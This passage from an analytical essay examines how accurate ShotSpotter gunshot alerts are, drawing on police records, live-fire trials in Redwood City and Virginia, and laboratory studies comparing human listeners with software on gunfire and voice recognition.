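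Neither figure is a count of confirmed shootings. Many people who fire a gun in the street leave before the police arrive, so a real shooting may not lead to an arrest. A recovered gun might belong to someone who had nothing to do with the sound that set off the alert, and a real shooting usually leaves no gun behind. Wong himself said arrest rates shouldn't be the measure of the system's success.

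The study's numbers also fit poorly with other counts. City of Detroit (2022) lists 7,503 alerts between March 2021 and August 2022, more than the study has for a longer period. ShotSpotter's *Public Safety Success Story* credits the system with 257 seized firearms and shell casings from 953 incidents in its first two years in Detroit. Police can't have recovered at least one gun after each of 798 alerts if they recovered only 257 guns in all. The 798 is much closer to the number of incidents with casings, so the police data may put guns and casings under one heading. If so, 13.6 percent would be a better indicator of confirmed gunfire than it first appears. The police department could clear this up by explaining what the field records.

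Detroit police chief Todd Bettison credits ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, though he has also put the number at 78. Wong pointed out that these figures don't contradict the study, which covers an earlier and smaller deployment. SoundThinking, which was bidding for the city's next contract, declined to comment directly for Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*.

### Is there usually anything to find?

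The company's main reply to all these studies, which it also gave New York's comptroller, is that a shot may leave no trace, for instance if it came from a revolver. Eric Piza, a criminologist who has studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City, accepts this in Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024), but he considers false alerts another viable explanation. The reply is a sound explanation of how a real shot could end up as an unconfirmed alert, but it doesn't show that most unconfirmed alerts were real shots.

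Brooklyn Defender Services argue that the reply fails because confirmation rates are low in every city and every year, whoever the police are. But the rates would also be low everywhere if gunfire seldom left evidence that officers could find in half an hour. The rates vary a good deal, too. Police in Dayton, Ohio, reported no crime of any kind after 95 percent of alerts, according to the MacArthur Justice Center, while in Boston nearly 70 percent of alerts were dead ends.

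Officers responding to a 911 call about gunfire face the same dark streets and missing casings as officers responding to an alert, so it helps to compare what they find. In Kansas City, Piza found that incidents in the ShotSpotter area were 15 percent more likely than 911 calls to end as "unfounded", according to Michigan Chronicle's *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. (Kansas City police use the word when they can't confirm gunfire, while New York police use it when they decide the sound was something else.) If 40 percent of the calls had ended that way, 46 percent of the incidents in the ShotSpotter area would have. Unconfirmed reports are therefore not unique to ShotSpotter. The comparison can't show that the alerts are accurate, though, because people who call the police also mistake firecrackers for guns.

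### What different records can settle

Casings are good evidence that somebody fired a gun, although on a street with frequent shootings they may date from another night. Finding no casings is much weaker evidence that nobody did. Police in Atlanta found casings after only 3 percent of alerts in the first half of 2019. In Detroit the share was roughly 12 percent, according to SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*. SoundThinking's analysts had reviewed the sounds from both cities. Detroit's police send a unit back the next day to search again, which probably accounts for part of the difference. To learn from missing casings, a city would have to record how long officers searched and whether they got out of the car.

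Emergency calls seem more promising because they come from people who were there, but a caller may mistake the firecracker that triggered an alert for gunfire. In New York, police had a 911 call for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. A call can also lead police to confirm an alert as a shooting, so most confirmed shootings would be expected to have one.

The lack of a 911 call is even harder to interpret. In Detroit, 711 of 7,503 alerts, or 9.5 percent, came with a call, and both the city and SoundThinking conclude that residents fail to report about 90 percent of gunfire. That conclusion assumes that every alert was gunfire. If half of the alerts had been firecrackers that nobody phoned about, residents would have reported 19 percent of the real shots. The Chicago Inspector General cites research which found that 12.4 percent of gunfire in Washington, DC, led to a call, but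 the researchers used ShotSpotter's data to count the gunfire.

911 calls help establish whether anyone was hit. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found a 911 call for 50 of the 52 incidents in which gunfire wounded or killed someone. If Detroit's residents report shootings about as often as Durham's do, an alert without a call probably had no victim, though it could still have been real gunfire, such as someone firing into the air.

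The best evidence that an alert was false is another source for the sound. Brooklyn Defender Services report that the ACLU of Massachusetts reviewed Boston's police records and found that 16 percent of alerts corresponded to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles, garbage trucks or construction. If the officers were right about the sources, at most 84 percent of Boston's alerts were real. Some officers may have guessed, since a spent firecracker on the pavement doesn't rule out a gunshot. Even so, this share and New York's 5 percent are far above the 0.36 percent of alerts that customers nationwide reported to the company as false in 2022. The cities and years differ, but police sometimes seem to know that an alert was false and not tell the company.

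New York's log also shows alerts rising by 200 to 250 percent around the Fourth of July, while the confirmed share falls. This is indirect evidence that analysts mistake some firecrackers for gunfire, since the same pattern would be expected if they let through a fairly constant share of firecrackers and the number of firecrackers suddenly rose. The pattern recurs around New Year's Eve, but it is more ambiguous then because celebratory gunfire doesn't leave victims either.

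Video could confirm or rule out gunfire in individual cases, because it can show a muzzle flash or a boy with a firecracker. The New York auditors list it among the kinds of evidence that confirm a shooting but give no separate figure for it. A city could try to resolve every alert that fell within view of a working camera. Streets with cameras wouldn't be typical, but far fewer than 82 percent of their alerts should remain unexplained.

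### How far the records limit precision

New York's figures for June 2023 give a range for the precision of the alerts. Suppose first that police were right about the 122 confirmed and the 47 unfounded alerts. If none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, precision was 122 out of 940. If all of them were, it was 893 out of 940:

$$\frac{122}{940} = 13\% \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{122+771}{940} = 95\%.$$

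These records are consistent with anywhere from one alert in eight to nineteen in twenty being correct. The lower limit would fall to 3.5 percent if all 89 confirmed shootings with a 911 call had rested on the call alone, which is unlikely, because only 33 confirmed shootings would then have had other evidence.

To get from this range to an estimate, one would need to know how often police manage to confirm a real gunshot. Call that share $e$. If police never confirm a false alert, then precision is the confirmed share divided by $e$:

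| Share of real gunshots that police confirm ($e$) | Precision in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 13.7% | 95% |

The company and its critics disagree about $e$, the share of real shootings where police find evidence. Critics who call every unconfirmed alert false assume that $e$ is 100 percent, which can't be right because revolvers don't eject casings for police to find. For the company's usual claim of 97 percent accuracy to be roughly true of New York, police would have to miss the evidence of about six shootings in seven. That could be true of single shots at night, but it would need measuring. None of these studies estimates $e$, and it can't be calculated from the share of confirmed alerts alone.

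### What the records leave out about the analysts

An analyst approved each of the 47 alerts that New York's police called unfounded, so if the police were right, the analysts were wrong every time. The police records don't show how the software had classified those sounds. It may have labelled all 47 as gunfire, in which case the analysts failed to correct it, or it may have correctly labelled some as firecrackers before an analyst overrode it. A city would have to do different things to reduce each kind of failure.

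The analysts' false-alarm rate also cannot be calculated from these records, because it depends on how many other sounds they correctly dismissed. With 2,000 correct dismissals in New York that month, the rate would be 2 percent if only the 47 alerts were false and 29 percent if all 818 were. With 8,000, it would be 0.6 percent and 9 percent, respectively. The comptroller's auditors say that reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors pick up, but they don't give a number.

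Police don't go out to dismissed events, so the unconfirmed share of alerts can't show how many dismissed events were gunshots. But the New York audit contains a small record of misses, based on shootings that police learned about in other ways. In Manhattan in 2022, the company published 1,518 alerts. Police told it of 156 confirmed shootings that the sensors had missed and 57 that the system had detected but classed as something else.

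Those 57 are gunshots that the software or an analyst dismissed. The contract formula compares them with all 1,518 published alerts, which makes them look rare. A fairer comparison would include only the alerts that police confirmed as shootings. If police confirmed between 17 and 20 percent of Manhattan's alerts, as they did citywide in the two months that the auditors sampled that year, that would be about 260 to 300 alerts, and the software or an analyst dismissed roughly one in six of the confirmed shootings that the sensors detected.

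This is a rough estimate for the borough where the system did worst, and Manhattan's confirmation rate may have been different. The estimate could also be too low, because an alert leads officers to the casings that confirm it, whereas they have to learn of a dismissed shot some other way. The auditors' definition of these errors covers both reviewers' decisions and automatic dismissals, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 57 an analyst heard, though the company's files should show that.

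### Comparing ShotSpotter with Flock's Raven

One might hope to learn what the analysts contribute by comparing ShotSpotter with a system that has none. San Jose, in California, has used Flock Safety's Raven, and it is tempting to set the share of Raven alerts that police confirmed there beside New York's or Chicago's. It isn't certain that nobody at Flock reviews the recordings. But even if the software decides alone, such a comparison could easily give the wrong answer, as two invented cities show:

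| | City with analysts | City without analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshots that the software forwards | 400 | 300 |
| Other sounds that it forwards | 1,600 | 300 |
| Published alerts | 540 | 600 |
| Published alerts that are really gunshots | 380 | 300 |
| Precision | 70% | 50% |
| Share of real gunshots that police confirm | 20% | 60% |
| Confirmed share of alerts | 14% | 30% |

The analysts in the first city recognise 95 percent of gunshots and wrongly approve 10 percent of other sounds, which raises precision from 20 to 70 percent. The second city's alerts are less reliable, but its police confirm twice as large a share of them because they search harder or accept weaker evidence. Comparing the two systems by the bottom row would therefore wrongly suggest that the analysts make alerts less reliable.

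With different numbers, this comparison could make the analysts look better than they are. The two systems use different microphones and software, and the cities differ in their buildings, fireworks, guns and police. Confirmation rates vary widely even among cities that all use ShotSpotter's analysts, so a gap of ten or twenty points between San Jose and one of those cities may have nothing to do with human review.

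A city could compare the two products fairly by installing both systems on the same blocks and having police investigate every alert in the same way, without knowing which system had sent it. But the sensors and software would still differ, so this test would not isolate the analysts' contribution. That would require investigating the sounds on which the analyst and the software disagreed within one system, including those for which no alert went out.

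## Trials with real gunfire

In a live-fire trial, testers choose the weapon, place and time of each shot, record them, and check what the system reported. Unlike officers who arrive at an empty street, they know what made the sound. They also know about shots that produced no alert, so they can count the misses. Litch and Orrison (2011) explain in *Draft Technical Report For SECURES Demonstration in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia* that data from everyday police work can't provide this count. Calls to 911 don't fill the gap either, because residents had phoned about only 43 percent of the gunfire that officers confirmed in Newport News and 39 percent in Hampton.

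### Redwood City, June 1997

Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues tested an early version of ShotSpotter in Redwood Village, a flat neighbourhood of about one square mile in Redwood City, California (*A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System*, 1999). Eight rooftop sensors sent sounds by telephone line to a computer in the police dispatch center.

The researchers had proposed 120 test events with live ammunition, plus firecrackers. The police suggested 20 events, and the researchers, the police and the manufacturer, Trilon Technology, agreed on 32. For safety, the tests used blanks instead of live ammunition, although blanks produce a somewhat weaker sound. A city ordinance ruled out the firecrackers.

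Over two days, a police officer and a researcher drove to randomly chosen addresses, where the officer fired one to four blanks from a .38 pistol, a 12-gauge shotgun or an MP5, which the researchers call an assault rifle. They worked from 10 am to 3 pm and from 7 to 10 pm, which avoided rush hours and therefore many car horns and backfires. Dispatchers and Trilon's technicians weren't told the place, time or gun in advance. The researchers discarded the first event because the press attended and Trilon knew the time and place, which left 31 events.

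| Weapon | Events | Detected | Located automatically | Located with a technician's help | Not located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Pistol | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| MP5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 31 | 24 (77%) | 14 (45%) | 12 (39%) | 5 (16%) |

The researchers rounded the detection rate to "nearly 80 percent". With only 31 events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59 to 90 percent, so the system might have been missing anywhere from one shot in ten to four in ten.

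The system missed 4 of 10 events in places where nobody had reported gunfire in the previous year, compared with 2 of 21 in places with at least one report. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, but Mazerolle and colleagues suggest that sound travels more freely in the places with reports. If so, sensors tend to miss the same shots that residents don't hear, and a city that checks its system against 911 calls will overestimate how much gunfire it detects.

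### Objections to the Redwood City figures

Hansen and Bořil object most strongly to the claim that the system located 84 percent of the events. That figure counts 14 events that the software located alone and 12 that it located only after a Trilon technician adjusted its settings and reran the search. The executive summary gives only the total. ShotSpotter was still using results from that summary in its advertising in 2016.

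They also argue that the technician's help has no equivalent in real use, because nobody then knows where the shot came from and so nobody can tell that the computer got it wrong. This is true if the computer put the dot in the wrong place, but if it produced no dot, a technician on duty could notice and try again without knowing where the shot came from. The researchers never define when an automatic location counted as a failure. The technician also sat in the dispatch center with a researcher who was on the phone to the colleague in the field, so he knew a test was under way and might have overheard an address.

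One shotgun event counts as located although the system never detected it, so shotguns have nine detections but ten locations. This probably also explains why the misses by neighbourhood add up to six and those in the table to five. A later journal article by the same team, Watkins, Green Mazerolle and colleagues (2002), gives 25 detections instead of 24, but still 26 locations.

Another problem was that during the trial the researchers replaced the MP5, the weapon the system was worst at detecting, with a pistol or a shotgun at five addresses. Hansen and Bořil say this artificially raised the detection rate, and the researchers wrote that it "greatly assisted" the system. The effect on detection was probably small. If the researchers had used the MP5 for those five events and each weapon had kept its measured rate, the system would have detected about 23 events instead of 24. The automatic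 location rate would have fallen more, from 45 to about 35 percent, because the software located no MP5 events on its own.

The trial also favored the system when a sensor broke down. Shots at three addresses failed to register automatically, so the researchers fired there again and postponed the remaining events until the sensor worked. They disclosed this and warned that breakdowns could lower the detection rate in everyday use. They asked Trilon how often sensors failed but couldn't get the data.

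The trial didn't test ShotSpotter's analysts, because the company had none in 1997. It did compare the software alone with the software assisted by a technician, who helped locate 12 of the 17 events that the software couldn't locate by itself. But he was an engineer adjusting the location software, which takes a different skill from recognising a gunshot by ear.

Dispatchers had the role closest to an analyst's. They could replay six seconds of sound from any sensor and judge whether it was a gun, a string of firecrackers or a backfire. Mazerolle and colleagues called this a "reality check" and expected it to prevent unnecessary police trips. They didn't test whether dispatchers could tell these sounds apart. Because the trial used no firecrackers, it could have tested only whether dispatchers recognized gunfire, not whether they could rule out firecrackers.

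### Hampton and Newport News, 2006

Researchers from the Center for Society, Law and Justice at Texas State University tested SECURES, a competing system that ShotSpotter's maker bought in 2009. SECURES sent its alerts to police dispatchers with no analyst in between. Police officers in two neighbouring Virginia cities fired live rounds into bullet traps and set off firecrackers and bottle rockets, and the researchers recorded the time and place of each bang.

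In Hampton, the system detected all 59 shots from the three larger pistols but only 6 of 18 from a .22. It gave no alert for 12 popping balloons, but 5 of 14 firecrackers and 9 of 12 bottle rockets set off an alert.

The system normally required four sensors to pick up a sound before it sent an alert. The researchers used the recorded data to work out what would have happened with a stricter rule:

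| Sensors required | Gunshots that set off an alert (of 77) | Fireworks that set off an alert (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65 (84%) | 14 (54%) |
| 5 | 62 (81%) | 8 (31%) |
| 6 | 53 (69%) | 5 (19%) |
| 8 | 40 (52%) | 2 (8%) |
| 10 | 21 (27%) | 0 (0%) |

In the table, eliminating the fireworks also eliminates two-thirds of the gunshots that the system had been catching. This contradicts the executive summary's claim that false positives can fall to near zero with a relatively small loss of true positives. The only step with a small loss is the first, from four sensors to five, which removes 6 fireworks and loses 3 gunshots.

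In signal detection theory, the required number of sensors is a threshold. Raising it from five to nine reduces both hits and false alarms but leaves $d'$, which measures how well the system distinguishes guns from fireworks, at about 1.4. Improving that requires some other kind of information about the sound. The SECURES alerts included a little, since they indicated whether the source was on the ground or in the air. Police who ignored aerial alerts under the four-sensor rule would have responded to 79 percent of gunshots and 38 percent of fireworks.

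An analyst who listened to the recordings could in principle add much more. Suppose the analyst from earlier, with an invented sensitivity of 0.95 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, had reviewed the 79 alerts from the four-sensor rule. The police would have received alerts for about 62 of the gunshots and one or two fireworks. No setting of the machine alone comes close to that. The Hampton trial had no analysts, so it could not measure their real rates.

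The percentages are also less precise than a sample of 77 shots would normally give, because the officers fired from only six locations. The sound of shots from the same spot passes the same walls to reach the same sensors, so those shots tend to have the same result.

In the Newport News trial, only 24 percent of 66 pistol shots set off any alert. The engineers first suspected that the bullet trap had absorbed the sound, so the researchers took the same trap to Hampton, where the system detected every shot fired into it. The cause was almost certainly radio interference, apparently from a nearby shipyard, which kept many of the sensors' messages from reaching the receiver.

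Police in Newport News had used the system for 11 months without noticing that it was probably missing most gunshots. Local officials learned how serious the problem was only from the trial, which took a few hours of firing a pistol and recording the results. This matters for ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure, which relies on police to notice missed shots.

### Why guns alone are not enough

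In the Virginia trial, the four-sensor rule caught the most gunshots but also let through more than half of the fireworks. If the researchers had fired only guns, they would have missed this problem and the four-sensor rule would have looked best. A three-sensor rule might have looked even better.

The same applies to analysts. Firing guns provides only four of the eight counts that a full test needs, the four for real gunshots. These are enough to calculate the analysts' sensitivity and how many gunshots they correctly reclassified after the software had labelled them as fireworks, but not the analysts' false-alarm rate or the precision of the alerts. Mazerolle and colleagues acknowledged that, without firecrackers, their trial could not directly measure false positives.

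Adding fireworks solves only part of the problem. Testers can light firecrackers and pop balloons, but they can't produce thunder or an exploding transformer on demand. Litch and Orrison point out that testers can produce only a small share of the sounds that might fool a system. A small trial can also miss a real weakness. The ten-sensor rule let through none of the 26 fireworks in Hampton, but a system that lets through 11 percent of fireworks would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 26.

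The precision of alerts during a trial means very little, because the testers choose the mix of sounds. In Hampton, with four sensors required and the balloons silent, 65 of 79 alerts (82 percent) came from guns. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but ten fireworks for every gunshot, precision would be 14 percent. A city can use those two rates from a trial, but it has to combine them with its own mix of sounds to estimate precision.

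### Could a trial include the analysts?

A web search found no published live-fire trial of a system with its analysts at work. SoundThinking or its customers may have run some without publishing the results, since a city that pays for the service has good reason to fire a few test shots. But to estimate a sensitivity of around 90 percent to within five points, testers need about 140 gunshots that reach an analyst. If the sensors and software pass on four shots in five, testers would have to fire about 175 shots and set off a similar number of fireworks. Redwood City's police thought 120 events were too many for one neighbourhood.

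The testers would also have to keep the trial secret from the analysts. Take an analyst with a $d'$ of 2 who wants to make as few errors as possible. On an ordinary night, when about a third of the forwarded sounds are gunshots, the best threshold is 1.32, which catches 75 percent of them and lets through 9 percent of other sounds. Suppose the company then announces that police will be firing test shots, and the analyst reasonably expects nine sounds in ten from that area to be gunfire. The best threshold drops to −0.1:

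| | Ordinary night | Announced trial |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshots expected among forwarded sounds | 35% | 90% |
| Gunshots published | 75% | 98% |
| Other sounds published | 9% | 54% |

Sensitivity rises by 23 points during the announced trial, although the analyst is no better at telling gunfire from other sounds. The increase comes with more false alarms, which the testers will never see if they fire only guns. An analyst who knows about the test may also listen more carefully than usual, which would make both sensitivity and the false alarm rate look better than they normally are.

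Keeping a trial secret from the reviewers is difficult but possible. Police dispatchers need to know about it, or they will send armed officers to confront the colleague firing the test shots into a bullet trap. The review center doesn't need to know, and it may be thousands of miles away. The testers would have to persuade somebody senior at the company to preserve the software's labels and the dismissed events without warning the staff. They should also spread the shots over several weeks, as blind tests in other fields mix known cases into ordinary work, because forty shots from one neighborhood in a single morning would reveal the trial to the reviewers.

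### Chicago's planned pilot

Chicago may soon be able to run such a trial. The city switched off ShotSpotter in 2024, and Mayor Brandon Johnson began looking for a replacement in February 2025. Nine companies bid, including ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city first planned to test one company's product but later decided to let all the short-listed companies take part, including SoundThinking, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

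Chicago's pilot has been delayed. In October 2026, Fox Chicago's *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended* said that testing in six police districts would probably begin within two weeks. In November, more than 72 percent of voters supported bringing back gunshot detection in a nonbinding referendum. On November 18, the City Council voted 43 to 7 to tell the chief procurement officer to issue a contract within 30 days. The vote was largely symbolic, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*, because an officer who misses the deadline only has to send a committee a written explanation eventually. In early December, the pilot was still only planned and the city had awarded no contract, according to CBS News' *Lyft/Divvy scooter and bike contract extension, gun detection tech are top-of-mind*.

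Johnson says that the "no-cost pilot" will let the city rigorously evaluate the products' "accuracy and reliability". Testing before signing a contract is sensible, but in his statement to Fox Chicago he didn't say how the city would measure effectiveness, how long testing would last, or whether the public would see the results before a decision. The news reports don't mention test shots or a separate measurement of human review, though the city's request for proposals may contain more detail.

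The pilot may also combine several technologies. CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system* (2026) names a product already used at Chicago's Navy Pier. If police receive alerts that draw on more than one product, it will be harder to tell which product was right, let alone which analyst.

If Chicago only counts what officers find after each alert, it will repeat the problem with its earlier police records, in which most alerts led to no evidence either way. It could instead have officers fire guns and set off fireworks in the six districts while every company's sensors record the same bangs. Hampton's police did this, so it must be possible to overcome the legal and practical obstacles. Each company would then hand over a log showing which bangs it detected, how its software labeled them, and what a human reviewer decided, if there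 was one. Comparing ShotSpotter's log with the testers' notes would show whether its reviewers were more accurate than its software. Companies that want the contract would find it hard to refuse, and the city will have much less leverage once it has signed.

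## Experiments on how well people recognise gunfire and whether they improve on a machine

In a laboratory, researchers can play the same recordings of known origin to many people and count their mistakes, which is much harder to do in a city. There are few experiments on how people hear gunfire, and most come from the US Army, which wants soldiers to know from the sound who is shooting and in what direction. Sherwin and Gaston (2013), in *Soldiers and marksmen under fire*, wrote that researchers had mostly measured the danger gunfire poses to hearing and had done little work on how listeners perceive it.

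### Incoming fire

*Experience Does Not Equal Expertise in Recognizing Infrequent Incoming Gunfire* (Sherwin and Gaston, 2015) reports the best-documented experiment, which compared 11 listeners who knew guns well with 11 who didn't. The experienced listeners were soldiers, veterans or civilian employees of the Defense Department. On average, they had used firearms since the age of 16 and had fired seven types of gun. The novices had fired about one type on average, and none claimed more than the lowest level of skill.

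The recordings were three-round bursts from an M4 carbine, made 16 metres from the shooter with one microphone in the line of fire and another off to the side. In the line of fire, the crack of the supersonic bullet arrives about 20 milliseconds before the muzzle blast, while at the side there is only the blast. The researchers played both kinds through desktop speakers, far more quietly than real gunfire and with no clue to direction except the crack. Listeners pressed one key for "shoot back" and another for "all OK". They practised with feedback until they got 80 percent right, and then judged 663 bursts without feedback, about three seconds apart. Of these, 150 (23 percent) were incoming fire. An answer counted as correct only if it came within a second.

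| | Incoming fire classed correctly | Other fire classed correctly | Response time, incoming | Response time, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 86% | 88% | 672 ms | 650 ms |
| Novices | 91% | 94% | 614 ms | 614 ms |

The novices did slightly better on every measure, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26 for accuracy). Going by the standard errors, the experienced group could be anywhere from about 15 points worse than the novices at recognising incoming fire to about 5 points better. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage from experience with guns unlikely, at least on this task, but it doesn't show that experience makes people worse at recognising gunfire.

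Small differences in accuracy matter more when most sounds belong to the other class. At these rates, an experienced listener would press "shoot back" about 191 times and be right 68 percent of the time (129 times), while a novice would press it about 167 times and be right 82 percent of the time.

The title refers to the difference between having heard a lot of gunfire and being good at a particular judgement about it. Sherwin and Gaston suggest, in what they call speculation, that people who shoot a lot mainly hear guns from behind or beside the muzzle and seldom from in front. They may therefore have learned a broad category, "gunshot", that doesn't depend on the bullet's crack, much as English speakers don't hear a distinction between consonants that matters in Thai. The novices had no such category and may have listened more analytically. Recordings of brain activity fit this idea, because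 a computer could identify the kind of burst more reliably from the novices' signals than from the experienced shooters'.

The novices may simply have learned to recognise the recordings, which takes no knowledge of guns. The researchers made all 663 bursts from only eight recordings, mixed with different background noise. On average, a listener heard each incoming recording about 38 times and each of the others about 128 times. Most people also found the task easy. In each group, 8 of the 11 scored above 90 percent, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups to show.

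The averages also conceal some poor listeners. If eight of the experienced group scored above 90 percent, and six of those above 95, the other three can't have averaged much more than 70. All three had presumably passed the same practice test as everyone else. (The experienced group of 2015 appears to be the same 11 people as in the 2013 experiment, since their ages, sexes and experience match, so the two papers don't amount to two independent tests of experienced listeners.)

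ShotSpotter prefers to hire former soldiers and police officers. Their experience may well help them recognise a gunshot, but it doesn't replace a test on the sounds they will judge. Experience on the job doesn't replace a test either. Analysts hear many sounds, but police never find out what made most of them, so an analyst can repeat a mistake for years without learning of it.

### Pistols, rifles and noisy backgrounds

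In another Army experiment, reported in Science News' *Army takes gun acoustics beyond 'bang'*, Jeremy Gaston and his colleagues recorded single shots from an AK-47, an M16, an M4 and two pistols, and asked people how similar they sounded. Listeners could tell the pistols from the rifles but had much more trouble telling one rifle from another. Gaston pointed out that they heard only single shots, and that in combat the rhythm of the fire and the pauses in it also carry information.

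This is mildly encouraging for the analysts, because people evidently hear differences between short bangs even without rhythm as a cue. But the easy comparison was between guns of quite different power, and a firecracker may sound more like a pistol than a rifle does. The listeners also never had to decide whether a sound was gunfire.

Background noise makes the task harder. *Effectiveness of uni-sensory and multisensory training*, a thesis on teaching people to identify weapon sounds, compared training by ear with training that also used another sense and found no significant difference. The type of background did matter, and people did worst with impulse noise, meaning other sudden sounds, which is roughly the background on the Fourth of July.

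### Nobody seems to have tested gunfire against fireworks

Every sound in these tasks was a weapon, but an analyst has to separate gunfire from everything else. The analyst's recordings may contain echoes and come from a rooftop sensor several streets away, whereas the Army's microphones stood 16 metres from the gun on a test range. Analysts also have a waveform and a map of the sensors, and they have somewhat longer than a second. Some of these differences make their work easier and others make it harder, so the Army's 86 to 94 percent isn't even a rough estimate of their accuracy.

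A web search found no published experiment in which people tried to tell gunfire from fireworks in city recordings of known origin. Such an experiment would not be expensive. In *Gunshot Or Firework?* (2017), the Chicago radio station WBEZ gave its audience labelled recordings of both to listen to with headphones. The subtitle, "Even The Experts Struggle", is believable but isn't a measurement. The station could have tested its listeners by hiding the labels, asking for answers and counting them.

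In *Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events*, Singh, Zhuang and Pawani (2021) popped plastic bags and found that a neural network trained on a popular collection of urban sounds, including gunshots, couldn't distinguish the pops from gunfire. The network failed because its training data didn't include that sound, and it could make the distinction once they added plastic bags to the data. Training on gunshot-like sounds should help human trainees too.

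Some evidence also suggests that software can be better than people at classifying everyday sound. *Assessment of Human and Machine Performance in Acoustic Scene Classification* (2017) compared listeners with computer systems at identifying the kind of place a recording came from, and found the listeners significantly less accurate. However, recognising a place from its background noise is a very different task from judging a single bang.

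### Voices

Critics of ShotSpotter's review most readily cite an experiment on voices. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a judge who listens to two recordings can tell if the same person is speaking in both, and whether software does it better. Geoffrey Morrison, who questioned the deadline for ShotSpotter's analysts, was one of the seven researchers.

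The recording conditions came from a real case. One recording in each pair sounded like a telephone call with other people talking in the background, and the other like an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. There were 31 pairs with the same speaker and 30 with different speakers. Some listeners knew the language and the accent, others knew the language but were less familiar with the accent, and others were less familiar with the language. In one condition people only listened, and in another they also saw the software's answer.

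Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) summarise the result in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, a later part of the same project. They write that every individual listener did worse than the software, and they make no exception for the listeners who saw its answer. If they mean this literally, it is surprising, because those listeners could have equalled the software by copying it.

Listeners did worse both in the share of pairs they got wrong and on a stricter measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which takes account of confidence. Instead of answering yes or no, the listener or the software gives a likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which says how many times more probable the recordings are if the speaker is the same than if the speakers are different. The cost is

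$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{same}}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{\text{different}}\log_2(1+\Lambda)\right],$$

where $N_s$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Lower is better. Somebody who always answers 1, meaning "I can't tell", gets a cost of exactly 1.

The measure heavily penalises people who are sure and wrong. Suppose a listener always gives odds of 100 to 1 one way or the other. The penalty is 0.014 for a right answer and 6.66 for a wrong one. If the listener is right 90 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.68, which makes the answers somewhat useful. At 80 percent it is 1.34, and anyone who takes the answers at face value would be better off without them. The break-even point is about 85 percent. Likewise, an analyst whose instructions mention "100% certainty" and who is not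 allowed to answer "probable gunfire" has to be right very often before the police can safely take that certainty literally.

### How far the voice results apply to gunshots

The Associated Press presented the voice study as evidence that people overestimate their ability to identify sounds, which somewhat overstates what the study found. The listeners were lay people with no training for the task, and the software was good and had been tested for exactly this kind of recording. ShotSpotter's analysts, by contrast, take a two-month course, and it is unknown how well its software would perform on its own.

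Basu and colleagues also review earlier research on voices, which had more mixed results than their own study. Software usually beat lay listeners, but forensic practitioners trained in phonetics made as many errors as the software in one study and fewer in another. Such practitioners are arguably more similar to the analysts than a judge is. However, the software in these studies was often a generation or two older than today's.

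The length of the recording also mattered. In one study, listeners spent about 18 seconds on each voice recording and had an error rate of 27 percent after the researchers pooled their answers. Software had an error rate of 7 percent when given 20 seconds of audio and 23 percent when given only 5. In another study, people did better than an older type of software on clips under 10 seconds. This doesn't show that people would have the advantage with gunfire, even though a gunshot lasts only a few milliseconds, because a voice provides more information over many words, while a gunshot provides little more after its echoes have died away.

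People probably differ widely in how well they recognise gunfire, as they do with voices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, organised an evaluation of voice recognition with deliberately difficult pairs of recordings. Individual lay listeners missed between 13 and 90 percent of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched between 10 and 97 percent of the others. Some leaned heavily towards "same" and others towards "different". Trained analysts should differ much less, but a company can only find out how much by testing each one.

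Morrison told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether ShotSpotter's system does better with a reviewer than without one, and that the company should carry out a validation to show that it does. His experiment gives a reason to ask but can't answer the question for ShotSpotter, which detects a different sound, uses different software and has trained reviewers.

### Would several analysts do better than one?

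If one listener is unreliable, a city might ask for several. Bali and colleagues designed an experiment with juries in mind, using groups of up to 12 people. Each person first judged a pair of recordings alone, and then the group discussed the pair on a video call and agreed on an answer. The researchers used 12 of the earlier pairs, and in half of these both recordings were of the same speaker. They could then compare each group's agreed answer with the average of its members' individual answers.

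When people work independently, their random errors partly cancel out when their answers are combined. Bali and colleagues cite an experiment on fingerprints in which individual experts missed 15 percent of matches and wrongly declared a match in 2.8 percent of the other cases. Taking the majority answer of three experts reduced the missed matches to 4 percent and the false matches to zero. But they also cite research in which people saw one another's estimates before giving their own. The average became less accurate, and people became more confident in it.

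A majority doesn't always help, either. If each of three independent judges is wrong with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

For $e = 0.10$ this is 2.8 percent, but for $e = 0.60$ it is 65 percent. Novices in the fingerprint experiment wrongly declared a match in 60 percent of cases, and their majorities did so in 71 percent. So a panel of analysts would catch one person's lapse of attention, but if a kind of firecracker fools most analysts, a panel would class it as gunfire more often than a single analyst would.

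### When a person improves on the machine

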